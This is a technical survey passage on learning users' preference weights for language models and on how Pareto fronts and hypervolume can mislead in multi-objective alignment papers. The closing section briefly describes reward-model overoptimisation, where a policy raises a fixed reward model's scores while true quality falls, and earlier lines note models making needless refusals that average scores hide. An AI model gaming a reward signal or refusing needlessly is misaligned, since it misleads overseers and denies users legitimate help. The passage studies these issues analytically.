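Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of responses. The first 15 comparisons determined each volunteer's weights. In the other 15, volunteers preferred the personalised version of a GPT-4o response to the original 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This is encouraging for so few questions, although some of the gain could come from rewriting the response, regardless of whose weights were used. Personalising some responses with another volunteer's weights would have tested this.

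In simulations, PReF was as accurate with 15 chosen questions as with more than 40 random ones. Responses based on instructions that users had written themselves beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five answers. A language model made these judgements on the users' behalf, but the result supports the idea that people are better at choosing between responses than at describing what they want.

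Answering direct questions can also be easier than writing instructions. A baseline in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) has users rate, from 1 to 5, preferences such as how important real-world examples are to them. *VISTA* (2026) infers a user's values from a few survey answers and, unlike AMPLe, stops when another question is unlikely to add much information.

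### UserAlign: finding a response instead of the weights

If the user only wants one good response, exact weights may be unnecessary. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, introduce UserAlign, which generates a fixed pool of responses to a question and searches for the one the user likes best. It describes each response by an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and assumes that the user's preferences are a weighted sum of those numbers. Each round has three steps:

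1. Take the response that is best under the current estimate of the weights.
2. Compare it with the response that could beat it by the most under any weights still considered possible.
3. Rule out all weights that contradict the user's answer.

The search stops when no remaining weights put another response ahead by more than a chosen margin. If it used the firework scores instead of embeddings, UserAlign could stop after one question. If the user picks A over C, the helpfulness weight is at least 0.5, so A is at least as good as the other three responses. AMPLe would continue with more comparisons, because the exact weight could matter for the next prompt.

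Step 3 treats every answer as correct, like AMPLe with γ = 0. If the answers contradict one another so that no weights remain, UserAlign uses the weights that fit the answers best. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people have clear and stable preferences in a short session. They tested a more cautious version that allows for errors, but it had not settled on a dinner suggestion after 199 comparisons.

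The next table gives win rates against a response generated without personalisation. GPT-4o-mini simulated users with different personalities, and the baseline estimates the weights from random pairs.

| Task | Responses in the pool | Comparisons by UserAlign | UserAlign's win rate | Baseline's win rate (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 20 | 19.1 | 98.7% | 90.0% (20) |
| Travel | 20 | 20.7 | 100% | 85.3% (20) |
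| Varied questions | 20 | 21.1 | 96.3% | 81.6% (20) |
| Images | 40 | 49.3 | 94.7% | 84.0% (50) |

UserAlign used about one comparison per response. The text embeddings have 64 dimensions, so 20 different responses will almost always vary in independent ways. Knowing that one response beats another then proves nothing about the other 18. Each comparison therefore eliminates only one response, and finding the winner with certainty takes at least 19 comparisons.

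The estimate becomes useful well before that. With a pool of 1,000 food suggestions, UserAlign's choice after 20 comparisons had a win rate of 96.7%, compared with 82.7% for the baseline. Its main advantage may therefore be finding a good response early rather than proving which response is best.

Pădurean and colleagues also ran a study with 960 people, some of whom played a given character while others followed their own tastes. Among those following their own tastes, UserAlign's food suggestion won 85.8% of the time after ten comparisons, against 76.7% for the baseline. For images, the win rates after 20 comparisons were 82.4% and 79.2%, a difference within the margin of error. UserAlign's win rates were higher among participants who played a character, at 89.2% for food and 90.0% for images.

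A session took about seven and a half minutes, including the instructions and the final evaluation. That may be worthwhile for designing a game character, but it is a long time to spend deciding what to have for dinner. UserAlign also starts over with each new question, whereas AMPLe can reuse the weights it has learned.

### Are dominated responses worth asking about?

In *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that AMPLe may ask about responses that others already dominate, as in the question about C and D, where B dominates D. Their method, MPG-DPO, uses the answers to train the model itself. It drops every response that is worse than another under all the weights consistent with past answers, and asks only about trade-offs that those answers leave open. After the user picks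 A over C, it would not need to ask about the firework responses again.

With Qwen2.5 7B, MPG-DPO had a win rate of 60.7% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness. Choosing the pairs most informative about the weights, which is close to AMPLe's approach, gave 59.2%. The gap was similar with Mistral 7B. But Zhang and colleagues did not test AMPLe itself, and they used another language model, Kimi-K3, to simulate the user.

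The objection is reasonable for training, because a comparison between two poor responses teaches the model little about good ones. It is weaker for learning the weights. Although D is a bad response, the user's choice between C and D still shows how much helpfulness matters to them.

### Preference Orchestrator: asking nobody

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, predict the weights from the prompt alone, so the user doesn't have to answer any questions. They train a small network, the adapter, on existing preference data. For each prompt, the target weights come from the scores of the response that people preferred:

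wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / (exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(rₘ/τ)),

where τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. Developers can use the adapter's weights in ordinary weighted-sum reinforcement learning, or insert them into the prompt of a model that accepts a preference vector.

This formula measures what the preferred response is good at, which may differ from why people preferred it. Suppose the preferred response scores (0.9, 0.6) on helpfulness and harmlessness and the rejected one scores (0.9, 0.2). They are equally helpful, so harmlessness is the only one of the two scores that can explain the choice. With τ = 1, the formula still gives helpfulness 57% of the weight, because it doesn't use the rejected response's scores.

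The target weights also depend on the arbitrary zero point of each reward model. Adding 1 to every helpfulness score would raise the weight on helpfulness in this example from 57% to 79%. AMPLe doesn't have this problem because it uses only differences between scores.

Despite this, the reported results are good. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on the four UltraFeedback objectives and compared the adapter's weights with equal weights for every prompt. The table also includes supervised fine-tuning and the best result from the other methods they tested. The first two columns are win rates, and MT-Bench is a score out of 10.

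| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 48.5% | 7.71 |
| Equal weights | 41.4% | 44.2% | 7.20 |
| Best other method | 44.1% | 62.0% | 7.97 |
| Preference Orchestrator | 47.3% | 63.5% | 7.93 |

On Arena-Hard, AMPLe beats the best other method by only 1.5 points. It beats equal weights by 19 points, but equal weights did worse there than supervised fine-tuning alone. The weights also may not need to vary by prompt, since a better set of fixed weights might help just as much. A simple test would be to use the adapter's average weights for every prompt.

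Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that the adapter approaches the best possible performance as its training data grows. However, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the adapter's shortfall, so the shortfall could stay large even as the bound shrinks towards zero.

The adapter gives the same weights to everyone who enters the same prompt, so it cannot serve both a user who wants exact figures about fireworks and one who wants a short explanation. Its prediction could still be a better starting point for AMPLe than a uniform belief, and a few comparisons could then adjust the weights to the individual user.

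## Asking people during the search: reference points, conversation and active labelling

AMPLe uses a person's answers to update its estimate of their weights, but it does not change the underlying language model. In interactive optimisation, the answers also guide the search for new solutions. The method shows a solution, the person says what should improve and what they would give up for it, and the method looks for a new solution that fits. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) points out that exploring a whole Pareto front is inefficient if someone will pick only one point from it.

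Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev (2016), in *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, list the typical steps:

1. Estimate the best and worst value of each objective along the front, and show them to the person.
2. Generate a starting solution, such as a neutral compromise.
3. Ask for preferences, for example a target value for each objective.
4. Generate one or more new solutions that fit those preferences.
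5. If there are several, ask the person to pick the best so far.
6. Stop if the person wants to. Otherwise, return to step 3.

### From weights to targets

*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) lists the Zionts–Wallenius method of 1976 among the early examples. The person compares pairs of solutions, and the method works out which weights are compatible with the answers and uses them to generate better solutions. Like AMPLe, it assumes that people value a solution at the weighted sum of its scores. Zionts and Wallenius designed it for linear problems, whose fronts have no dents. With the three firework responses A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.5, 0.5) and C (0.2, 0.9), it could never offer B, because B lies in a dent between A and C.

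Reference-point methods ask for targets instead of weights. The person names a desired score aᵢ for each objective, and the method finds the solution y that maximises

minᵢ wᵢ(rᵢ(y) − aᵢ) + ρ · [w₁(r₁(y) − a₁) + … + wₘ(rₘ(y) − aₘ)].

The first term is the surplus over the target for the objective that does worst against its target. The weights wᵢ stay fixed and can put the objectives on a common scale. The term with the tiny constant ρ breaks ties so that the method doesn't return a dominated solution. This is close to Tchebycheff scalarisation, but the person can move the target.

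Suppose a developer uses this method to choose between A, B and C, with both weights at 1. The table shows each response's worst surplus for three successive targets.

| Target (helpfulness, harmlessness) | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.7 | B |
| (0.8, 0.3) | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.6 | A |
| (0.6, 0.5) | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | B |

The developer first asks for the best score on each objective and gets B. B isn't helpful enough, so the developer asks for 0.8 on helpfulness and accepts 0.3 on harmlessness. The method returns A, which includes exact figures and a complete set-up. The developer reads it, decides it includes too much, and sets a more cautious target, which leads back to B.

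None of these targets is attainable, but the method can still use them. Wierzbicki (1979) concludes in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization* that any point, attainable or not, can replace the weights and still lead only to Pareto-optimal solutions. This includes targets that are too low. For a target of (0.4, 0.3), the method returns B, which exceeds the target on both objectives, even though D (0.4, 0.4) would also satisfy it.

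The full algorithm also shows alternatives. It measures the distance between the target and the solution found. Then, for each objective in turn, it relaxes only that objective's target by that distance and solves the problem again. With the first target, (0.9, 0.9), the distance is about 0.57, and the two relaxed targets lead to A and C, so the developer sees the whole front in the first round. The second target is only 0.14 away from A, and both relaxed versions lead to A again. The closer the target is to the solution found, the smaller the part of the front the developer sees, and the more detailed the view.

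Miettinen and colleagues note that people can use this method without being consistent or understanding complicated concepts. But it doesn't necessarily help them find a better target. In NIMBUS, another classical method, the person instead says whether each objective's current value should improve, stay the same or be allowed to get worse.

### What people learn during the search

In the example, the developer could have stated the second target in advance but had to read response A to arrive at the third. Miettinen and colleagues consider this kind of learning an important advantage of interactive methods. People learn which combinations are attainable and how one objective depends on another, and they may change their minds about what they want. They often explore widely first, then refine their choice within one region.

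*What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that preferences depend on context and that people often work them out only when they have to choose. If so, AMPLe's hidden preference vector may not exist before the questions start. *Interactive multiobjective optimization from a learning perspective* (Belton, Branke and colleagues) distinguishes between the person's learning and the formal model's learning about the person. AMPLe is designed to help the model learn, while the reference-point method relies almost entirely on the person learning.

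Interactive methods are hard to evaluate when preferences change, because there is no fixed right answer to compare the result with. Miettinen and colleagues suggest looking at whether the person becomes convinced of a solution, rather than whether the algorithm reaches a mathematical optimum. But people may also stop because they are tired. Ceyhan cites earlier experience in which sessions often ended after a few rounds and the final choice could depend on the starting point. A developer who saw C first might settle on a more cautious model than one who saw A first.

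User studies can avoid this difficulty by telling participants which preference to act on. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), 21 people chose AI-generated magazine covers to match a given editorial goal, such as high realism or a balance between realism and vivid colour. This tests how well people can communicate a preference, but not how they form one.

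### ParetoChat: a language model as the interface

Many people are not used to setting numerical targets. Ceyhan, who works at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, built ParetoChat to let them steer a search in ordinary sentences. ParetoChat searches for solutions to conventional optimisation problems, such as which courier should deliver which order. It uses a language model only as the interface and does not train or align it.

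Several language-model agents share the work. One classifies each message as feedback, a request or both. The main agent turns each request into a formula, which can be a weighted sum, a target, a strict order of priorities or a limit on one objective. An ordinary solver finds a solution, and another agent presents it and explains the formula so that the user can correct any misreading of the request. Other agents record feedback and summarise the session.

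In one example, a user asked ParetoChat to balance cost and delivery time and got a plan that cost €9,000 and took 36 minutes per order. The user then asked for about 30 minutes. ParetoChat set this as a target and found a plan that cost €25,000 and took 34 minutes. The user found this too expensive and asked for something in between, so ParetoChat searched only between the two plans and found one that cost €14,000 and took 35 minutes.

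Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with NIMBUS and the reference-point method. A language model played the user, and a hidden formula set the user's preferences. The model could look up the formula's score for each solution but couldn't see the formula itself. The reference-point method took a number for each objective and, for k objectives, returned up to k + 1 solutions. NIMBUS took a classification of the objectives and returned up to four solutions. ParetoChat took a sentence and returned one solution.

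The table gives the average number of solutions the simulated user evaluated, followed by the remaining gap in value. A gap of 0% corresponds to the best point on the front, and 100% to the worst. The hidden formula was a weighted sum. The knapsack problems involve choosing items within a weight limit, and set partitioning is related to courier assignment but simpler.

| Problem | Reference points | NIMBUS | ParetoChat |
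|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, 2 objectives | 13.3 / 2.82% | 14.0 / 0.96% | 5.3 / 0.84% |
| Knapsack, 3 objectives | 18.1 / 1.60% | 17.8 / 6.36% | 6.1 / 4.15% |
| Knapsack, 4 objectives | 19.5 / 1.58% | 14.8 / 6.18% | 5.6 / 6.46% |
| Set partitioning, 2 objectives | 9.5 / 0.35% | 10.5 / 0.25% | 5.6 / 0.43% |

ParetoChat users had far fewer solutions to read but made about as many requests. ParetoChat did worse when the hidden formula penalised large shortfalls more heavily than small ones, and its gap was then the largest of the three methods on every problem.

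Part of the gap came from stopping early. When Ceyhan told the simulated user to continue for at least 15 rounds, the gap with three objectives fell from 4.15% to 1.7%. That is about the same as the reference-point method's gap, after 11 solutions instead of 18. With four objectives, the gap fell to 3.6%, still more than twice that of the reference-point method.

The simulated user had fixed preferences and received an exact score for every solution, so these experiments don't test whether ParetoChat helps people discover what they want. The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote and interpreted the requests, so misunderstandings may be more common when people write the requests.

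Some problems did occur when Ceyhan applied ParetoChat to past courier data. In a city with 449 orders, the user asked for the solution with the least delivery delay. The agent put 80% of the weight on delivery delay, which gave a total of 288 minutes. The user then asked for the minimum achievable and got the same weights and solution. A third attempt, with 90% of the weight on delivery delay, gave 285 minutes. The agent gave delivery delay strict priority only after the user asked for the "lexicographic method", the technical name for this. The total was again 285 minutes, but the pickup delay was longer than before.

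The misreading added only three minutes of delay, but a user who didn't know the technical term might have kept asking. The agent was also inconsistent, because in another city it gave delay strict priority as soon as the user asked to minimise it.

Requests for a solution "in between" two earlier ones can fail in a different way. The company's solver doesn't accept limits on objectives, so the agent blended the weights that had produced the two earlier solutions. One result had a pickup delay of 8 minutes, although the earlier solutions had delays of 4 and 5 minutes.

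### Learning from requests that may be misread

*Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) studies how much a system can learn from requests like "cheap and clean hotel". The system treats this as a ranking, with price first and cleanliness second. It then recommends a hotel and observes the hotel's scores and how much the user valued it. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. The algorithm's regret is the total value lost compared with always choosing the best option.

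Cao and colleagues prove that with rankings alone, regret can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. This is because, in their model, adding the same amount to every weight doesn't change how likely each ranking is, but it can change which hotel is best. Suppose one hotel scores 0.6 for price and 0.1 for cleanliness, and another scores 0.3 and 0.8. With weights of 1 and 0, the first hotel wins by 0.6 to 0.3. Adding 1 to both weights makes the second win by 1.4 to 1.3. The problem would disappear if the weights had to sum to 1, as in a preference vector, because that would fix the added amount, which rankings can't reveal.

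Combining rankings with the observed values gives a better guarantee than using the values alone. Over T rounds, regret grows at most in proportion to √(T log T), compared with √T · log T for an earlier method. At 20,000 rounds, the length of the hotel experiment, the new bound is about a third of the earlier one if the constants are equal.

The guarantee can also hold when some rankings are misread. If half or more are corrupted, no method can reliably recover the preferences. When fewer are corrupted, a modified algorithm can detect and discount many of them. It performed well in simulations where one language model wrote hotel requests and another interpreted them. But the proof assumes that each request is equally likely to be corrupted, whereas ParetoChat misread the same request three times in a row.

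A bandit algorithm can run for thousands of rounds when each round takes little compute, as in recommending a hotel or choosing one response from a language model. That many rounds would be impractical if each one required training a new model.

### OGC-DPO: choosing which label to ask for

OGC-DPO, the method in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (November 2026), collects answers to questions during language-model training. Each question is about which of two responses is better on one objective, such as helpfulness. No question is about how much harmlessness to give up for more helpfulness.

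In each round, the model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. With two objectives, there are 6,000 possible questions and a budget of 300 labels. The method scores each question by

|q − pₖ| · √(φᵀVₖ⁻¹φ).

Here q is the probability that the first response is better according to the model's own implied reward. A small LoRA adapter trained on earlier labels produces pₖ, a prediction of how an annotator would judge the pair on objective k. The vector φ is the direction in which a label on this pair would move the model, compressed and scaled to length 1. The matrix Vₖ records the directions covered by earlier labels on objective k.

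Suppose the pair is A and C, and the model favours A with a probability of 67%. If the adapters predict that annotators would prefer A 67% of the time for helpfulness and 33% for harmlessness, the first factor is 0 for helpfulness and 0.34 for harmlessness, so annotators would be asked only about harmlessness. After that question is answered, the second factor slightly reduces the scores of similar questions about harmlessness. If this were the first label on that objective, another question with the same φ and predictions would score about 5% lower.

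In each round, the method chooses 300 questions one by one, obtains their labels, updates the adapters and trains the model with DPO. It uses the capped version of CAGrad, with equal weights, to combine the objectives' gradients. The first round picks questions at random because there are no labels yet to train the adapters on. Six rounds use 1,800 labels in total.

The table gives the average reward and the lower of the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety prompts. ActiveDPO and APO are earlier methods for choosing pairs to label.

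| Model | Random questions | ActiveDPO | APO | OGC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.37 / 5.43 | 8.56 / 1.58 | 8.61 / 1.96 | 10.72 / 6.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.27 / 3.79 | 5.46 / 1.34 | 7.87 / 5.30 | 8.71 / 7.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.42 / 8.54 | 9.31 / 8.42 | 8.98 / 7.64 | 9.66 / 9.13 |

OGC-DPO performed best throughout, with its clearest gains on the weaker objective. Choosing questions at random is the fairest baseline, because ActiveDPO and APO label every chosen pair on all objectives, so their 300 labels cover only 150 pairs. This may be why they had lower average rewards than random selection.

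With four objectives from UltraFeedback and five from HelpSteer, OGC-DPO again had the highest average reward for every model. But its lead over random questions was only 0.1 to 0.7 points, on scores of roughly 70 to 80. The error bars come from repeated evaluations, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the models were trained again.

The same reward models supplied all the labels and scored the results. With human annotators, the savings might be smaller. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* counts each label as one unit, even when two labels concern the same pair. An annotator who has read two long responses to judge their helpfulness can probably judge their harmlessness with little extra effort. The paper acknowledges that counting pairs would make more sense if one annotation returned all the labels.

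The selection rule can also waste labels on trivial conflicts. In one of the paper's examples, both responses refuse to give out a senator's home address and end with the same sentence. The reward models score one slightly higher for helpfulness and the other clearly higher for harmlessness. The paper calls this conflict uninformative. But if the adapters predicted these labels perfectly, the first factor would be at least 0.25 for one of the two objectives, whatever the model's preference.

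### What each round would cost

Neither ParetoChat nor OGC-DPO lets someone try a trained language model, ask for a different trade-off and have training continue towards it. Mukherjee and colleagues called for interactive methods when they introduced HaM. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), which also presents MOPO, instead aims to serve users without asking them for preference vectors.

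Computing time is an obvious obstacle. Lee and colleagues needed about 9.3 GPU hours to train each of their separate 7-billion-parameter models. ParetoChat's simulated users typically made about seven requests. If each request required training such a model, a session would take about 65 GPU hours, compared with 102 for training all eleven models in advance. The saving would be much larger with five objectives, because even a coarse grid would need 126 models and almost 1,200 GPU hours. But a developer can train the models in a grid in parallel, while an interactive search can't train the next model until the person answers. Even with eight GPUs, the person would wait over an hour between rounds.

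If a model took a preference vector as input, each new round would require no training. MAESTRO trained such a model in about the time it takes to train a single separate model. A developer could measure the model's average scores at a range of preference vectors, then use the reference-point formula to find the vector that best fits a person's target. The person would read sample responses, since average scores can hide needless refusals, and then adjust the target.

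This would work only within the range of trade-offs the model has learned, and some models barely respond to the weights in their prompts. It also wouldn't help someone who discovers a preference that none of the objectives measures, such as a person who accepts the model's refusals but finds them condescending. The developer would then need a new reward model and another training run. Ceyhan acknowledges a similar gap in ParetoChat, which does not systematically detect criteria missing from the problem. This is a serious limitation because discovering what one cares about is a main reason to use an interactive method.

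### Whose preferences?

Miettinen and colleagues assume a single decision maker, and Ceyhan notes that ParetoChat has no mechanism for group decisions. But many people share one language model, and they may set different targets. Osika and colleagues point out that the decision maker can be a committee or a city council, and say more study is needed of how different principles of justice affect agreement within such groups.

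Suppose 90 users want response A and set its scores as their target, while 10 users want C and do the same. Averaging the targets gives (0.83, 0.27), and the reference-point formula selects A. The minority asked for 0.9 on harmlessness and gets 0.2. If the developer instead minimises the largest shortfall of any user, the formula selects B, which leaves each group 0.4 short on the objective it cares about most. Both rules use the same answers, so the developer still has to choose how to combine users' preferences after asking for them.

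A model that accepts preference vectors could give A to one group and C to the other. That may be the best solution for humour or length, but with fireworks the neighbours bear some of the risk and have no say in choosing the target.

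## What a reported Pareto front shows

Most evidence for multi-objective alignment methods consists of plotted fronts and their hypervolumes. Both depend on the researchers' choices, such as where to put the reference point and which results to plot. The plotted scores also come from reward models, which can fail to predict what people want.

### Why papers report hypervolume

One set of models is better than another if it matches every model in the other and includes at least one that the other doesn't match. The better set always has the larger hypervolume, as long as the reference point lies below all the scores. But Li, Chen and Yao (2020) point out in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* that in many pairs neither set is better, because each contains a model that the other doesn't match.

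Hypervolume also ranks these pairs. *Faster Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2014) adds that hypervolume can be calculated without knowing the true front. Inverted generational distance, another common indicator, needs a set of points that represents the true front, and nobody has such a set for a language model.

When neither set is better in this sense, the hypervolume comparison depends on which trade-offs the measure favours. Li and colleagues note that it favours knee points, which are well-balanced trade-offs. It also treats all objectives alike. They warn that in software configuration, where correctness comes first, hypervolume can favour invalid products that score well on cost and features. Similarly, when a developer treats harmlessness as a requirement, hypervolume can favour models that fail it but score well on other objectives.

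### How the reference point picks the winner

Suppose one method produces two models that score the same as A (0.9, 0.2) and C (0.2, 0.9) in the firework example, and another produces a single model, E, that scores (0.6, 0.6). Neither set dominates the other. With (0, 0) as the reference point, A and C together have a hypervolume of 0.32 and E has 0.36, so E ranks higher by hypervolume.

Moving the reference point to (−0.5, −0.5) reverses the ranking, although no model has changed. The rectangles of A and C each measure 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98 and overlap in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so together they cover 1.47, while E covers 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. The ranking flips once the reference point is about 0.07 below zero on both objectives. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives a similar example with objectives to minimise, in which one set scores higher than another from the point (11, 9), by 44 to 40, but lower from (10,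 11), by 48 to 49.

A common rule places the reference point slightly beyond the worst scores, by a tenth of the range on each objective. Lee and colleagues apply it to the results of all the methods they compare, at all preference vectors. With only A, C and E in the comparison, the rule puts the reference point at (0.13, 0.13), and E wins by 0.22 to 0.10. Adding a baseline that scores (0, 0) moves the reference point to (−0.09, −0.09), and A and C win by 0.49 to 0.48. Adding a weak baseline can therefore change which of two other methods comes first. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) takes the range from non-dominated solutions only, which would avoid this problem.

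Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore not comparable. Panacea scored 915 for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails in its original experiments and 7.72 in the reimplementation by Lee and colleagues. Most of this hundredfold difference must come from the scales and reference points, though the reimplementation may well have been worse. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) uses a small reward model to steer a frozen model. It reports hypervolumes from 69 to 129 on safety prompts, but its definition leaves the reference point z unspecified.

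### When a ratio looks dramatic

The hypervolume of a single model is a product with one factor per objective, so moderate differences multiply. *APEX* (2026) describes a method that adjusts reward weights while training an image generator on four objectives, which are text accuracy, human preference, freedom from image defects and visual appeal. The table compares this method with equal fixed weights and with training on text accuracy alone.

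| Model | Text accuracy | PickScore | DeQA | Aesthetic | Hypervolume (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 | – |
| Text accuracy only | 0.92 | 22.44 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.00 |
| Fixed weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 | 0.41 |
| APEX | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 | 4.49 |

The reference point here is the model's scores before training. The text-only model gained a lot in text accuracy, but it gets zero because it fell slightly below that point on two objectives. The 0.01 drop on DeQA alone would have been enough for a zero.

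*APEX* reports 10.9 times the hypervolume of fixed weights. This ratio is the product of the relative gains on the four objectives: about 0.8 for text accuracy, 1.5 for PickScore, 2.1 for DeQA and 4.4 for the aesthetic score. The model trained with fixed weights renders text more accurately, so APEX does not dominate it, although the paper says that the ratio "quantifies this Pareto dominance".

Elsewhere in the same paper, the ratio is 3.2. That calculation uses scores from early in training as the reference point and counts ten checkpoints (saved versions of the model) per run. With that reference point, the two final models in the table would differ by a factor of only about 2.3.

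The effect can be far larger with five objectives. In *A Tale of Two Problems*, Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026) use Tchebycheff scalarisation to decide how much weight each training dataset should get. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, their method had a hypervolume of 4.87, about 5,700 times the 0.00085 of an earlier method called MoCo. Yet by another measure in the same paper, MoCo's scores would need to rise by only 24% to match the new method on every objective. The new method is better, but not by a factor of thousands. A model whose scores are less than six times as far above the reference point as another's on each of five objectives can have a hypervolume 5,700 times as large.

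### Stretching and bending the scales

Multiplying every score on one objective by ten, along with the reference point's value on that objective, multiplies every hypervolume by ten, so rankings and ratios stay the same. For example, APEX's division of PickScore by 26 and DeQA by 5 doesn't affect the 10.9.

Nonlinear rescaling does affect hypervolume comparisons. If we take the square root of every score and measure from (0, 0), A and C have a hypervolume of 0.65 and E has 0.60, so the winner changes again, even though every dominance relation stays the same. Zhang and colleagues use a nonlinear scale, with 1 divided by the loss as the score. Halving a loss of 2 then adds 0.5 to the score, while halving a loss of 1 adds 1.

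*APEX* cites an algorithm for calculating hypervolume whose running time grows as n^(K−2) · log n for n points and K objectives. With five objectives, preference vectors in steps of 0.1 would give 1,001 points, and the calculation would need roughly ten billion operations. A computer can do that far more quickly than it can generate and score responses for 1,001 preference vectors. Running time matters more when an algorithm has to recalculate the hypervolume throughout a search.

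### Other measures

The 24% figure comes from the epsilon indicator, which is the smallest improvement, as a factor or an added amount, that would let one set match everything in another. E would need 0.3 more on both objectives to match A and C, while A or C would need 0.4 more to match E. Epsilon requires no reference point, but it measures only the worst shortfall. *Dominance Move* shows two sets with equal epsilon values even though one covers the front better.

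Neither hypervolume nor epsilon measures whether users get the trade-off they ask for. A model that mistakenly gives A to users who want harmlessness and C to those who want helpfulness still has a hypervolume of 0.32. The mean inner product detects this mistake. For each preference vector, it takes the weighted sum of the scores that the model achieves when given that vector, then averages these sums. Over eleven evenly spaced vectors, the average is 0.74 for a model that always gives the better of A and C, and 0.36 for one that always gives the worse.

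| Measure | A and C | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 0.32 | 0.36 | E |
| Hypervolume from (−0.5, −0.5) | 1.47 | 1.21 | A and C |
| Hypervolume of the square roots, from (0, 0) | 0.65 | 0.60 | A and C |
| Epsilon (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.30 | E |
| Mean inner product | 0.74 | 0.60 | A and C |

The measures also rank methods differently in practice. For summaries, Lee and colleagues found that Panacea had the lowest hypervolume of five methods (0.79) but the highest mean inner product (0.67). MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume but only the third-highest mean inner product (0.60).

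The ranking of methods by inner product can also change if one objective's scores are multiplied by a constant, though adding a constant changes every method's result equally. Percentage gains in the inner product mean little because the zero point is arbitrary. Xie and colleagues report that UniARM raised the mean inner product by 30% over PARM, from 2.75 to 3.58, but if we add 1 to all the scores, the same gain becomes 22%.

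The inner product is an average, so Lee and colleagues also report the lowest weighted score across preference vectors and the gap between the highest and lowest. They warn against reading the gap alone, because a model that ignores preferences can do well on it. For example, a model that always gives B (0.5, 0.5) would have a perfect gap of zero.

### What the points are

The points on a plotted front can be any of three things:

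- **Models for different preferences.** Lee and colleagues and Xie and colleagues plot one point for each of eleven preference vectors. A user can choose among these points, provided the model responds reliably to the vector.
- **Checkpoints of one training run.** APEX's second comparison uses ten of them, and Lu and colleagues average the non-dominated checkpoints of each run. A developer could release any one of these, but nobody designed them to cover a range of preferences.
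- **Clusters of prompts.** The plots for HaM show each policy once per cluster, which gives users no extra choice.

When a front is built from the checkpoints of one run, unstable training can raise its hypervolume. Suppose one run passes through C and ends at A. Its checkpoints together have a hypervolume of 0.32, while the final model alone has 0.18. Another run improves steadily on both objectives and ends at (0.55, 0.55). Its last checkpoint dominates all the others, so its front is a single point with a hypervolume of 0.30. The first run scores higher because it lost most of its harmlessness during training.

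If a policy scores like A on half of the prompts and like C on the other half, a plot by cluster shows it as two points far apart, while averaging over all the prompts gives a single point, (0.55, 0.55).

Measurement noise can also create a front. If a model's true scores are (0.5, 0.5) and two evaluations give (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), the hypervolume rises from 0.25 to 0.29. Discarding dominated points makes this worse, because the luckiest measurements are the most likely to be kept. Repeated training runs help show which differences are real. For example, MAESTRO's lead of 0.008 over Bone Soups on summaries is much smaller than their standard deviations of 0.111 and 0.026 over five runs. APEX's results come from single runs.

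### Averages and dominance

Some papers average the scores along a front and compare the averages. A and C average (0.55, 0.55), higher than B on both objectives. But neither A nor C dominates B, and a user who wants B's balance would not get it from either model. A developer could offer the average only by sending requests to A and C at random.

A method's average scores can even fall when it offers more models to choose from. Adding B to a method that produces A and C lowers its average from 0.55 to 0.53 on both objectives, although users can still choose A or C. Establishing dominance requires comparing the points themselves, as Mukherjee and colleagues did for HaM, and those points have to be models that someone could choose.

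### Fronts that depend on the reward model

The scores on the axes are estimates. Suppose the reward model overrates refusals and gives C 0.9 for harmlessness, when people would give it only 0.45. B would then dominate C, so the true front would consist of A and B, and its hypervolume from (0, 0) would be 0.33, not the reported 0.41.

Training makes such errors more likely. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that optimising a fixed reward model almost always raises its scores, while the quality people care about rises at first and then often falls. This is called overoptimisation. The standard test, introduced by Gao and colleagues, uses a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the data for a smaller reward model, which trains the policy, and the gold model then scores the policy's responses. Larger reward models and more data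 reduce the problem. Repeating the process with new reward models also helps, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the improvement levelled off after three rounds and did not eliminate the problem.

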